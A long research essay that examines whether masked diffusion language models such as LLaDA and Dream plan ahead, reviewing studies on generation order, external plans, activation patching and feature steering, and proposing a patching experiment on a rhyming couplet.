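Writing the end first removes the hard choice from the star graph, but in the couplet it mostly moves that choice to the first step. The star graph prompt names the target, so the model only has to copy T to the end of the path. The couplet prompt doesn't give the last word, so a model that writes it first has to choose between "rabbit", "habit" and other rhymes before it has written anything that leads up to them. It can't look up the rest of the line either, because many different lines can end in "rabbit". If the model picks a rhyme at random and then fits the line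 to it, it has written the goal first without choosing it well.

### Only the choice at the junction

The variant in which the model writes only H is the clearest test of looking ahead, because neither model can write B on the canvas first and then read it. In this variant, the diffusion model needed about as much data as the causal model.

Because the variant leaves only one position to fill, it removes the other masked positions, which can serve as latent tokens, as well as the order of writing. On a full canvas, the diffusion model could compute a guess at B in B's masked position and use it to predict H in the same forward pass. We therefore can't tell from the result how much of the original advantage came from committing B first and how much came from having a position in which to compute it. Keeping the full canvas and reading the model's prediction for H in the first step could separate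 the two. If the model picked the right arm well above chance with B still masked, it would have looked ahead before it wrote anything.

There is some evidence that masked models can find a path without writing its end first. Frydenlund's 2024 experiments included models trained with random masks, much as diffusion models are. Once they had learned the task, these models wrote the whole path as accurately in one step as over several, and they didn't adopt the reverse order. Their paths had only five nodes, compared with up to 20 in the later study. When paths are this short, the layers of one forward pass may be enough to trace them, so writing them in several steps would help less.

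Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) ran the same test on causal models in *The Depth Ceiling*, training them to output only the first node of the correct arm. A small transformer trained from scratch succeeded when arms had three nodes, as in the example, but failed at four. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning turned off and a few examples in the prompt, reached seven.

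The successful models also seem to work backward. In the small transformer, attention concentrated on the connections between the target and the center, at least when there were three or more arms. When the larger models failed on longer arms, they usually gave a later node on the correct arm instead of the first. We would expect this if they traced the path back from the target but stopped too early.

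The causal models may use much the same method as the diffusion model, but in their hidden states. When Xu and colleagues let models write out the backward trace before answering, the models solved arms of 20 steps after only 20 training updates. A diffusion model that fills in T, B and H is doing something similar. Its answer also serves as its written reasoning, so it doesn't have to hold the intermediate steps internally before it writes anything. The full sequence of steps still works from the goal to the first move, though Trainin and colleagues are right that this isn't look-ahead within a forward pass.

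### Who chooses the order?

No one told the diffusion models in these experiments to write backward, and their training masked positions at random. The reverse order came from the network and the sampling rule together. At first, the network's predictions can be most confident for the nodes named in the prompt and the node next to the target. The sampler fills in the position with the highest score, which makes the node before it easy to predict. If the sampler chose positions at random, the same network would write H before B about half the time in the example.

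Choosing what to write next by confidence can therefore produce an order that looks deliberate, even though no part of the system compares orders. The network represents how predictable each node is, but it doesn't need to represent that writing B now will make H easier later, and the rule doesn't use that information either.

Choosing the order can still greatly extend what a model can solve. Svete and Sabharwal prove that an idealized model that picks positions at random and predicts every masked token perfectly can't solve any problem too hard for a single forward pass, however many steps it takes. A random order might put the final answer first, so a perfect predictor would already need to be able to give that answer in one pass. A model that chooses its order can begin with the easy parts and use them to work out the rest.

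Masked diffusion models can't skip the hard orders during training. Trainin and colleagues cite *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim et al., 2025) for the point that these models have to learn a harder class of problems because they train on tokens hidden in every possible combination. During sampling, an adaptive order avoids many of the hard problems. This may be why He and colleagues' Sudoku models solved far more puzzles when they filled in tokens in order of confidence than in random order.

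The order a large model follows on ordinary text is harder to determine, because users often restrict it. The blocks that keep LLaDA from ending its answers too early also prevent it from writing the end of a long answer first. Trainin and colleagues tested the effect of blocks on the star graph by splitting a path of ten nodes into two blocks of five. The diffusion model filled the first block from left to right and the second mostly backward from the target. A couplet fits in one block, but the model would have to fill the earlier blocks of a long proof before writing its last step.

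Scores on ordinary planning problems don't settle whether writing the end first counts as planning. Trainin and colleagues compared released diffusion and causal models on Sudoku, Countdown and planning trips between cities. The diffusion models did better on the first two, and results on trips were mixed. The tests scored only the answers, not the order in which the models wrote them, and the models also differed in size and training.

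One could record the step at which LLaDA and Dream commit each word of the couplet's second line, and compare the results with those for unrhymed lines of similar length. If the last word came early only when the line had to rhyme, the rhyme would be affecting the order. If it came early in both, the cause might be the punctuation or the end-of-text tokens beside it. Running each model with the other's sampling rule would also help separate the rule's influence from the network's.

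### Plans from outside the network

Several methods for improving diffusion models use the word "plan" for something added to the network, and they provide different kinds of help.

Some models described as planning only choose which positions to fill next. Wang, Xiang and colleagues say one of their models plans when it checks all the unfinished blocks and starts with the one whose words it finds most predictable. This works like the confidence rule, but applied to whole blocks. The model doesn't compare what would happen if it started elsewhere.

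*Lookahead Unmasking Elicits Reliable Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* does make such a comparison. Its method, LookUM, proposes several orders for filling the canvas, measures the model's uncertainty along each, and favors those with less, on the assumption that a wrong token tends to make the rest of the text harder to predict. LookUM needs only two or three candidate orders to get its best results, and LLaDA with LookUM performs as well as LLaDA 1.5, which was improved by reinforcement learning.

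This is a search among alternatives, so LLaDA and LookUM together arguably plan in the strict sense, as the full Leela program does with its tree search. That doesn't show that LLaDA's network itself searches. The comparison also relies on the network's uncertainty, so it could miss mistakes the network is confident about.

In other methods, the model writes the plan as text. In Planned Diffusion, one of three systems presented in Jin's *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026), the model first writes an outline from left to right. The outline specifies the chunks of the answer and their intended lengths, and the model then fills the chunks in parallel. Unlike a rule for picking positions, the outline determines some of the content of the later text before the model writes it. Anyone can also read the plan directly, without using a probe.

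The plan can also come from another model. In *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, St Sauver (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem, then added it to LLaDA's prompt. The best kind of plan combined a short strategy with the key quantities. LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.6% to 87.2%. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a causal model of about the same size, improved less with the same plans, from 82.0% to 87.7%.

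St Sauver attributes the difference to a coordination problem. A diffusion model has to make distant parts of its answer fit together while most of the canvas is still empty, and a plan gives every position something fixed to attend to. The sampler may have made this problem worse by filling 256 positions in 64 steps, or about four tokens at a time. But doubling the number of steps raised accuracy by only 3.7 points, so filling several tokens at once can't account for most of the gain. The advantage for diffusion was larger on the programming problems in HumanEval and absent on Countdown, where both models gained 12.1 points.

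LLaDA did use the content of the plans. Plans with the wrong strategy lowered its accuracy by 16.3 points, while plans with altered numbers lowered it by only 1.1. The model seems to have taken its general approach from the plan and the numbers from the problem.

However, following a plan is a different ability from making one. When LLaDA wrote its own plans in a first pass, its accuracy hardly changed, and plans from two smaller Llama models lowered it. The gain therefore depended on a stronger model first working out how to solve the problem.

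## Which interventions can show a plan in a diffusion model

To find out how a diffusion model's hidden states affect its words, we have to change the hidden states and see which words change. The order in which the model fills its canvas doesn't show this. The methods researchers use to change hidden states in causal language models also run on diffusion models, but several of them don't measure the same thing there.

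### A patch lasts for one step

A patch in a causal model targets a layer and a position. In a diffusion model, it must also target a denoising step, because each step computes new hidden states, as Zhong and colleagues describe.

Suppose we patch the seventh position in state A, and the model's most probable ending changes from "rabbit" to "night". If the model still commits "His" in that step, the next step starts from the same canvas as it would have without the patch. With a sampler that always takes the top prediction, the finished line will be identical and end in "rabbit". A study that scores only finished lines would miss the patch's effect on the model's computation, so it should also compare the model's word probabilities in that step with and without the patch.

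Another option is to reapply the patch at every step while the model writes the earlier words, then remove it before the model commits the seventh and last word. Any change in the rhyme then has to come from the words committed in the meantime. If the patch is still there when the model commits the seventh word, it will change the rhyme simply because, in LLaDA, the state at that position produces that word. Separating this direct effect from the effect through the earlier words is harder in a causal model, where later positions can still attend to the patched state.

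The effect of an intervention also depends on the denoising step at which it is applied. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026) describes an earlier steering method that had most influence at early denoising steps and in middle-to-late layers. *Subliminal Clocks* cites work in which researchers could steer concepts only at certain stages. If an intervention has no effect at one step, that is therefore only weak evidence that it would have no effect at other steps.

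### Which words come in between

Nainani and colleagues require that suppressing a planning feature changes at least one token between the next token and the goal. A causal model generates tokens in text order, so these intermediate tokens also come between the two in time. A diffusion model can commit tokens out of text order, so the test has to define intermediate tokens by time, as those the model commits after the intervention and before the goal.

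Suppose the model writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" in the order 1, 4, 7, 2, 3, 5, 6. If we intervene as it writes "His", the only intermediate word is "like", which it writes before "rabbit". The words "hunger", "was", "a" and "starving" are also to the left of "rabbit", but the model writes them after it. If they change along with the rhyme, that shows only that the model was conditioning on the new rhyme. A word committed in the same step as the goal doesn't count either, because the sampler draws both from the same forward pass and neither can lead up to the other.

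A patch can also change the order in which the model fills positions. If it makes the model more confident about the fifth position than the fourth, the two runs will have different intermediate words, and we will learn little from comparing them. The simplest solution is to fix the order in both runs and study changes of order separately.

The other half of the test, finding a feature that ranks "rabbit" highly, should also be restricted to positions that output something else. Such a feature is expected at the seventh position, because the model has to output "rabbit" there.

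Nainani and colleagues assume that if a model plans for a later token, the plan will affect the tokens before it. A model that commits "rabbit" first can't meet this condition, however it chose the word, because it hasn't committed any tokens before then. To look for a plan, we would need to intervene on the other six masked positions in the step that commits "rabbit", for example by damaging the model's guess at "starving" to see whether "habit" becomes more likely.

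### When the goal word is already visible

Nainani and colleagues give the verdict "can't say" when the goal word is in the prompt, and the same verdict should apply when the word is on the canvas. In states B and C, a "rabbit" feature at the first position gets this verdict even if suppressing it changes the whole line. The verdict applies to a single step rather than the whole line, so the steps before the model committed "rabbit" may still be testable.

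We can also change the committed word. If we replace "rabbit" with "night" in state B, the model might write "moonless" instead of "starving" in front of it. This would show that the model can fit a line to a visible ending, as it would if we had typed the ending into the prompt, but not that it had planned an ending before one was visible. The swap is still a useful first check, because if a visible "night" doesn't affect the earlier words, a hidden guess at "night" probably won't either.

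*Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) describes how a diffusion model can use visible text without any plan. The paper studies induction heads, which are attention heads that find another place with the same context and copy the word there. The attention-only models had one to three layers. Each test sequence consisted of 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 tokens, with some positions masked, so the models could fill a gap only by copying from the other half.

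In a two-layer model, the repetition raised the log probability of the correct token by an average of 4.13 when the model had to copy from the left and 4.07 from the right. In the first layer, one head collects the token to the left of the gap and another collects the token to its right. Heads in the second layer use these neighbors to find the matching place in the other half. A diffusion model has to collect the neighbors first because every masked position holds the same mask vector, whereas a causal model can start its search from the current word.

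Catruna and Radoi supported this description with two kinds of intervention. They removed each head by replacing its output with its average over sequences that didn't repeat. Removing either of the two neighbor heads lowered the score by about 2, more than half of its value in the two-layer models. They also wrote prompts in which the left neighbor pointed to one answer and the right neighbor to another. The models gave both answers roughly equal probability, and removing one of the heads made them favor the answer that the other head supported.

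The models are tiny and the text is random, so large models may fill gaps in real text differently. But the conflicting prompts are a good way to study plans, because when two sources of information about the rhyme conflict, the model's output will show which one it used.

### Steering with features

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of LLaDA and six of Dream. They used separate autoencoders for masked and visible positions because the two may hold different information. To steer a model towards a concept, they added one feature's direction to the model's hidden states at each of 30 denoising steps. They did this at every position in Dream, but only at positions still masked in LLaDA.

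*DLM-Scope*, which appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference, scored feature steering by how much more of the target concept appeared in the text, plus 0.3 times any improvement in fluency. At layer 27, the deepest layer tested in Dream, the best score was 0.38, compared with −0.02 for Qwen2.5 7B. At layer 14, Qwen scored slightly higher, at 0.14 against 0.11. The paper concludes that feature steering often works better in diffusion models than in causal ones.

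Steering the features shows that they affect what the models write, but it doesn't test for planning. Dream has 28 layers, so positions can attend to each other in at most one layer after layer 27. Steering at layer 27 must therefore work mainly by changing the output at each position separately. The researchers also steered at every step, so they would have changed the final words directly even if the earlier words had no influence on them.

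Wang and colleagues also tracked how features change while Dream solves school mathematics problems. When the sampler chose positions by confidence, the strongest features at masked positions changed more in the early steps and then settled. In the deep layers, features also kept changing at positions where the word was already fixed. The states at "His" may therefore pick up information from later words, which is another reason to study the choice of "His" at the step when it was made.

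### A signal for how full the canvas is

Patching a state from one denoising step into another can also carry over information about how much of the canvas was filled at the earlier or later step it came from. *Subliminal Clocks*, by researchers mostly at Sapienza University of Rome and EPFL, shows that LLaDA-1.5 and Dream represent this amount internally, although it is not given to them as an input. A probe could estimate it from the hidden state at a single position, in every layer.

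To test whether the models use this signal, the researchers computed an average hidden state for each of 100 stages of completion. They then steered the model by subtracting the average for the current stage and adding the average for another:

new state = old state − average at the current stage + average at the target stage

At layer 29 of 32 in LLaDA, steering towards a fuller canvas made the model more confident, and steering towards an emptier one made it less confident. Random vectors of the same length had no consistent effect on confidence and changed the predictions about half as much.

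A patch from a late step can therefore make a model more confident even if the patch contains no information about the rhyme. In the earlier example, Dream's rule picks the seventh position (55% "rabbit", 45% "habit") over the fourth (60% "like", with the rest spread over forty words) because the seventh has lower entropy. Suppose a patch sharpens both predictions, which we can imitate by squaring every probability and rescaling. This raises "like" to 99% but "rabbit" only to 60%. The fourth position now has lower entropy, so Dream fills in "like" before the rhyme, and an experimenter could easily mistake the new order for a change of plan.

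The best protection is to take both states from canvases with the same number of masked positions. If that isn't possible, the experimenter can subtract the difference between the two stage averages from the patch and compare the result with a patch that contains only that difference. *Subliminal Clocks* measured confidence and entropy over whole sequences but didn't measure which words changed, so we don't know how often the stage signal alone would alter a rhyme.

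A patch can fail because later layers undo it. When the researchers in the same work steered at layer 6, later layers corrected most of the change before the model made its prediction. Catruna and Radoi found a similar signal in their small models. Patching it at one position, from a heavily masked canvas into a lightly masked one, produced on average about 40% of the expected rise in entropy. They had predicted only a partial effect, since later layers can compute the true share of masks from the other positions. A model could restore a rhyme in the same way, because "grab it" is still in the prompt.

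### Kong and colleagues on "global planning"

*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) is the published circuit study that comes closest to a claim about planning. It compares Qwen2.5 7B with Dream, and LLaMA-2 7B with DiffuLLaMA. In each pair, the first is a causal model and the second is a diffusion model that other researchers made from it by further training.

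For each task, they paired a prompt with an altered version that changes the answer. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection between parts of the network contributes to the difference in the output, and called the 1,000 strongest connections the circuit. The table shows the average layer of each circuit, weighted by these contributions.

| Task | What the model fills in | Kong and colleagues' label | Qwen2.5 → Dream | LLaMA-2 → DiffuLLaMA |
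|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | The name of the person who receives something | Causal | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Greater-than | A later year than the one in the prompt | Causal | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | A calculation that reaches a target | Global | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Semantic infilling | A missing phrase in the middle of a text | Global | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

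On the two tasks labeled global, the circuits moved to much earlier layers. On Countdown, Dream's circuit also shared only about 16 of its 1,000 connections with Qwen's. Kong and colleagues then set selected parts of layers 2 to 8 to zero in the diffusion model, and its accuracy on Countdown fell from 91.2% to 35.2%. Zeroing an equal number of random parts, or parts from later layers, left accuracy at 89.4%. The model therefore seems to depend heavily on its early layers for this task.

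Kong and colleagues write that the circuits move to early layers when a task requires "global planning". Their criterion for a global task is

ΔH = H(word | text to its left) − H(word | all the other text)

where H is Dream's entropy for the word. A task is global if ΔH is positive, so the label means that the text to the right helps to predict the word. This is true of most gaps in the middle of a sentence, and filling one in when both sides are visible doesn't require a plan. Countdown is a better candidate, because the first operation has to leave numbers from which the model can still reach the target.

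Even on Countdown, the method doesn't test whether the model's guess at a later number influences an earlier one. The altered prompt raises the target by one and reorders the available numbers, but the masked positions stay the same. The circuit therefore shows how information gets from the visible problem to the answer. Kong and colleagues also averaged over all denoising steps, which combines the first step, when nothing is committed, with later steps, when most of the calculation is visible.

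The early shift may have a simpler cause. A masked position starts with no content, so it has to collect information from the prompt in the first layers, and a longer answer has more such positions. The model fills in one token in the indirect-object task and 12 or 13 in Countdown.

The result for semantic infilling is also unstable. The average layer of Dream's circuit was 3.8 in the main experiment, which used three denoising steps, but in a separate check it was 10.6 with two steps and 10.7 with four. In that check, the shift from Qwen was only about 3 layers, less than the 4.3 layers for greater-than, which is supposed to be a causal task. Kong and colleagues don't seem to explain the difference.

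The experiments are good evidence that further training reorganized these models and that early layers matter for Countdown. They don't show that those layers plan, and Kong and colleagues decline to draw a general conclusion about early layers in planning tasks. One could test for planning by patching the masked position of the last number and checking whether the model chooses a different first operation.

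### An experiment on the couplet

No one appears to have published an intervention on a rhyme or any other goal token inside a diffusion model. The following experiment uses state D, "His hunger was like □ □ □". The model writes from left to right, so the last position stays masked until the end. LLaDA is the more convenient model because each masked position predicts its own word.

The experiment needs two first lines that have similar meanings but different rhymes:

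- "He saw a carrot and had to grab it"
- "He saw a carrot and just wanted a bite"

The first might lead to "a starving rabbit" and the second to "a moonless night". Before intervening, we should check that the model's prediction at the seventh position already depends on the first line, because otherwise there is no guess at that position for a patch to transfer.

The main test goes as follows:

1. Run the model on state D with each first line, and save the hidden states at the seventh position from the "bite" run.
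2. In the "grab it" run, replace the states at the seventh position with the saved ones, in every layer from a chosen layer upwards. Let the model commit the fifth word.
3. Put that same fifth word on the canvas of the "bite" run, save the new states, patch them in and let the model commit the sixth word.
4. Remove the patch and let the model write the seventh word.

Patching a range of layers prevents the seventh position from recovering the old rhyme from "grab it" partway through that range. The chosen layer can't be too near the top, because the other positions can use the patched states only in later layers. The two runs always have the same number of masked positions, so the signal for how full the canvas is should match.

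The first measurement is how far the patch moves the model towards a word that suits the new ending. For the sixth word, this is

shift = log [p(moonless) / p(starving)] with the patch − log [p(moonless) / p(starving)] without it

This measurement works even if the patch isn't strong enough to change the committed word.

The second measurement is whether the new words lead to the new rhyme. Following a test in *What’s the plan?*, we delete the first line and have the model predict the seventh word from the rest:

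lead-up = p(rhyme with "bite" | words written with the patch) − p(rhyme with "bite" | words written without it)

The final rhyme is less informative than it was for Ma and Rui, who scored only the rhyme in causal models. After we remove the patch, the first line still ends in "grab it", so the model may well rhyme with it and write "His hunger was like a moonless habit". This poor line would be good evidence that the patched guess had affected "moonless".

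We can also remove the seventh position's influence instead of changing it. In each layer, we replace what the other positions receive from it with an average over many couplets with different rhymes. We have to do this for every other position, including "like" and the prompt, or the information could still pass indirectly. Using an average disrupts the model less than cutting the attention completely, which would give it a kind of input that was absent from its training. If the guess at the ending influences the other words, those words should lead up to the rhyme less well after the replacement.

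Several controls are necessary:

- Patch in states from a different first line that also rhymes with "grab it". If this changes the words as much as the "bite" patch does, the cause is the disturbance or the topic.
- Ask for an ordinary sentence instead of a couplet. If the patch has the same effect, the model is probably responding to the meaning of "night" and not to the need for a rhyme.
- Patch the sixth position instead of the seventh while the model writes the fifth word. If the effect is equally large, information about the ending is spread over the canvas.
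- Put "rabbit" or "night" visibly at the end of the line. This shows how strongly the earlier words respond when there is no doubt about the ending.
- Run the patch in the other direction, from "grab it" into "bite", since the model may simply prefer some endings.

The experiment also needs many pairs of first lines. Ma and Rui used only five, which left their main success rate uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. If LLaDA's results vary as much between pairs, using 100 pairs would reduce the uncertainty to about 3 points.

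A more selective intervention would change only the sound of the ending. *What's the plan?* describes a feature in Gemma2 9B that is active on words ending in "-ight" and on the line break after the first line of such a couplet, but not on the line break after the second, where no rhyme is due. One could look for a similar feature at the seventh position of LLaDA's canvas using Wang and colleagues' autoencoders for masked positions. Adding that feature would be less likely to bring in the meaning of "night" along with its sound.

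### What each account predicts

| Account | The patch changes the fifth or sixth word | The new words lead to the new rhyme | Averaging out the seventh position weakens the lead-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial presence | No | No | No |
| Breadcrumbs | Yes | Yes, if the guess at the last word is what helps | Yes |
| Pre-caching | Yes | Only if the prepared information concerns the ending | Only if the prepared information concerns the ending |
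| Goal-directed plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If "rabbit" is only trivially present, the seventh position predicts it because the model must predict a token at every position, and that prediction doesn't affect the other positions. Unlike probes alone, the experiment can distinguish this from a goal-directed plan.

Breadcrumbs and a goal-directed plan predict the same results in every case, so patching a trained model can't distinguish them. Both can be true of the same line, because breadcrumbs explain where the guess at "rabbit" came from, while a goal-directed plan concerns what that guess does.

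Pre-caching is also about where the information came from, but it makes a further prediction. If training shaped the seventh position partly to help the others, the states there may contain something that affects the sixth word but not the seventh. We could test this by patching only the part of the state that can change without altering the prediction for the seventh word. A positive result could still come from circuit sharing, since every position uses the same parameters. Training a myopic diffusion model would be a more direct test.

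A null result would also be ambiguous. The sixth position can attend to "grab it" directly, so the model could compute a likely rhyme there and choose "starving" to suit it, without using the seventh position. We could check this by patching all the masked positions together, but any change in the sixth word would then be partly due to patching the state that produces it. The useful measurement would be the effect on the fifth word when we patch the sixth and seventh positions. In state D the fifth word is probably "a" with either rhyme, which leaves little room for an effect, so it would be better to repeat the test one step earlier, with "His hunger was □ □ □ □" on the canvas. The model would then have to choose the fourth word, and could write "like" to prepare for "a starving rabbit" or "growing" to prepare for "day and night".
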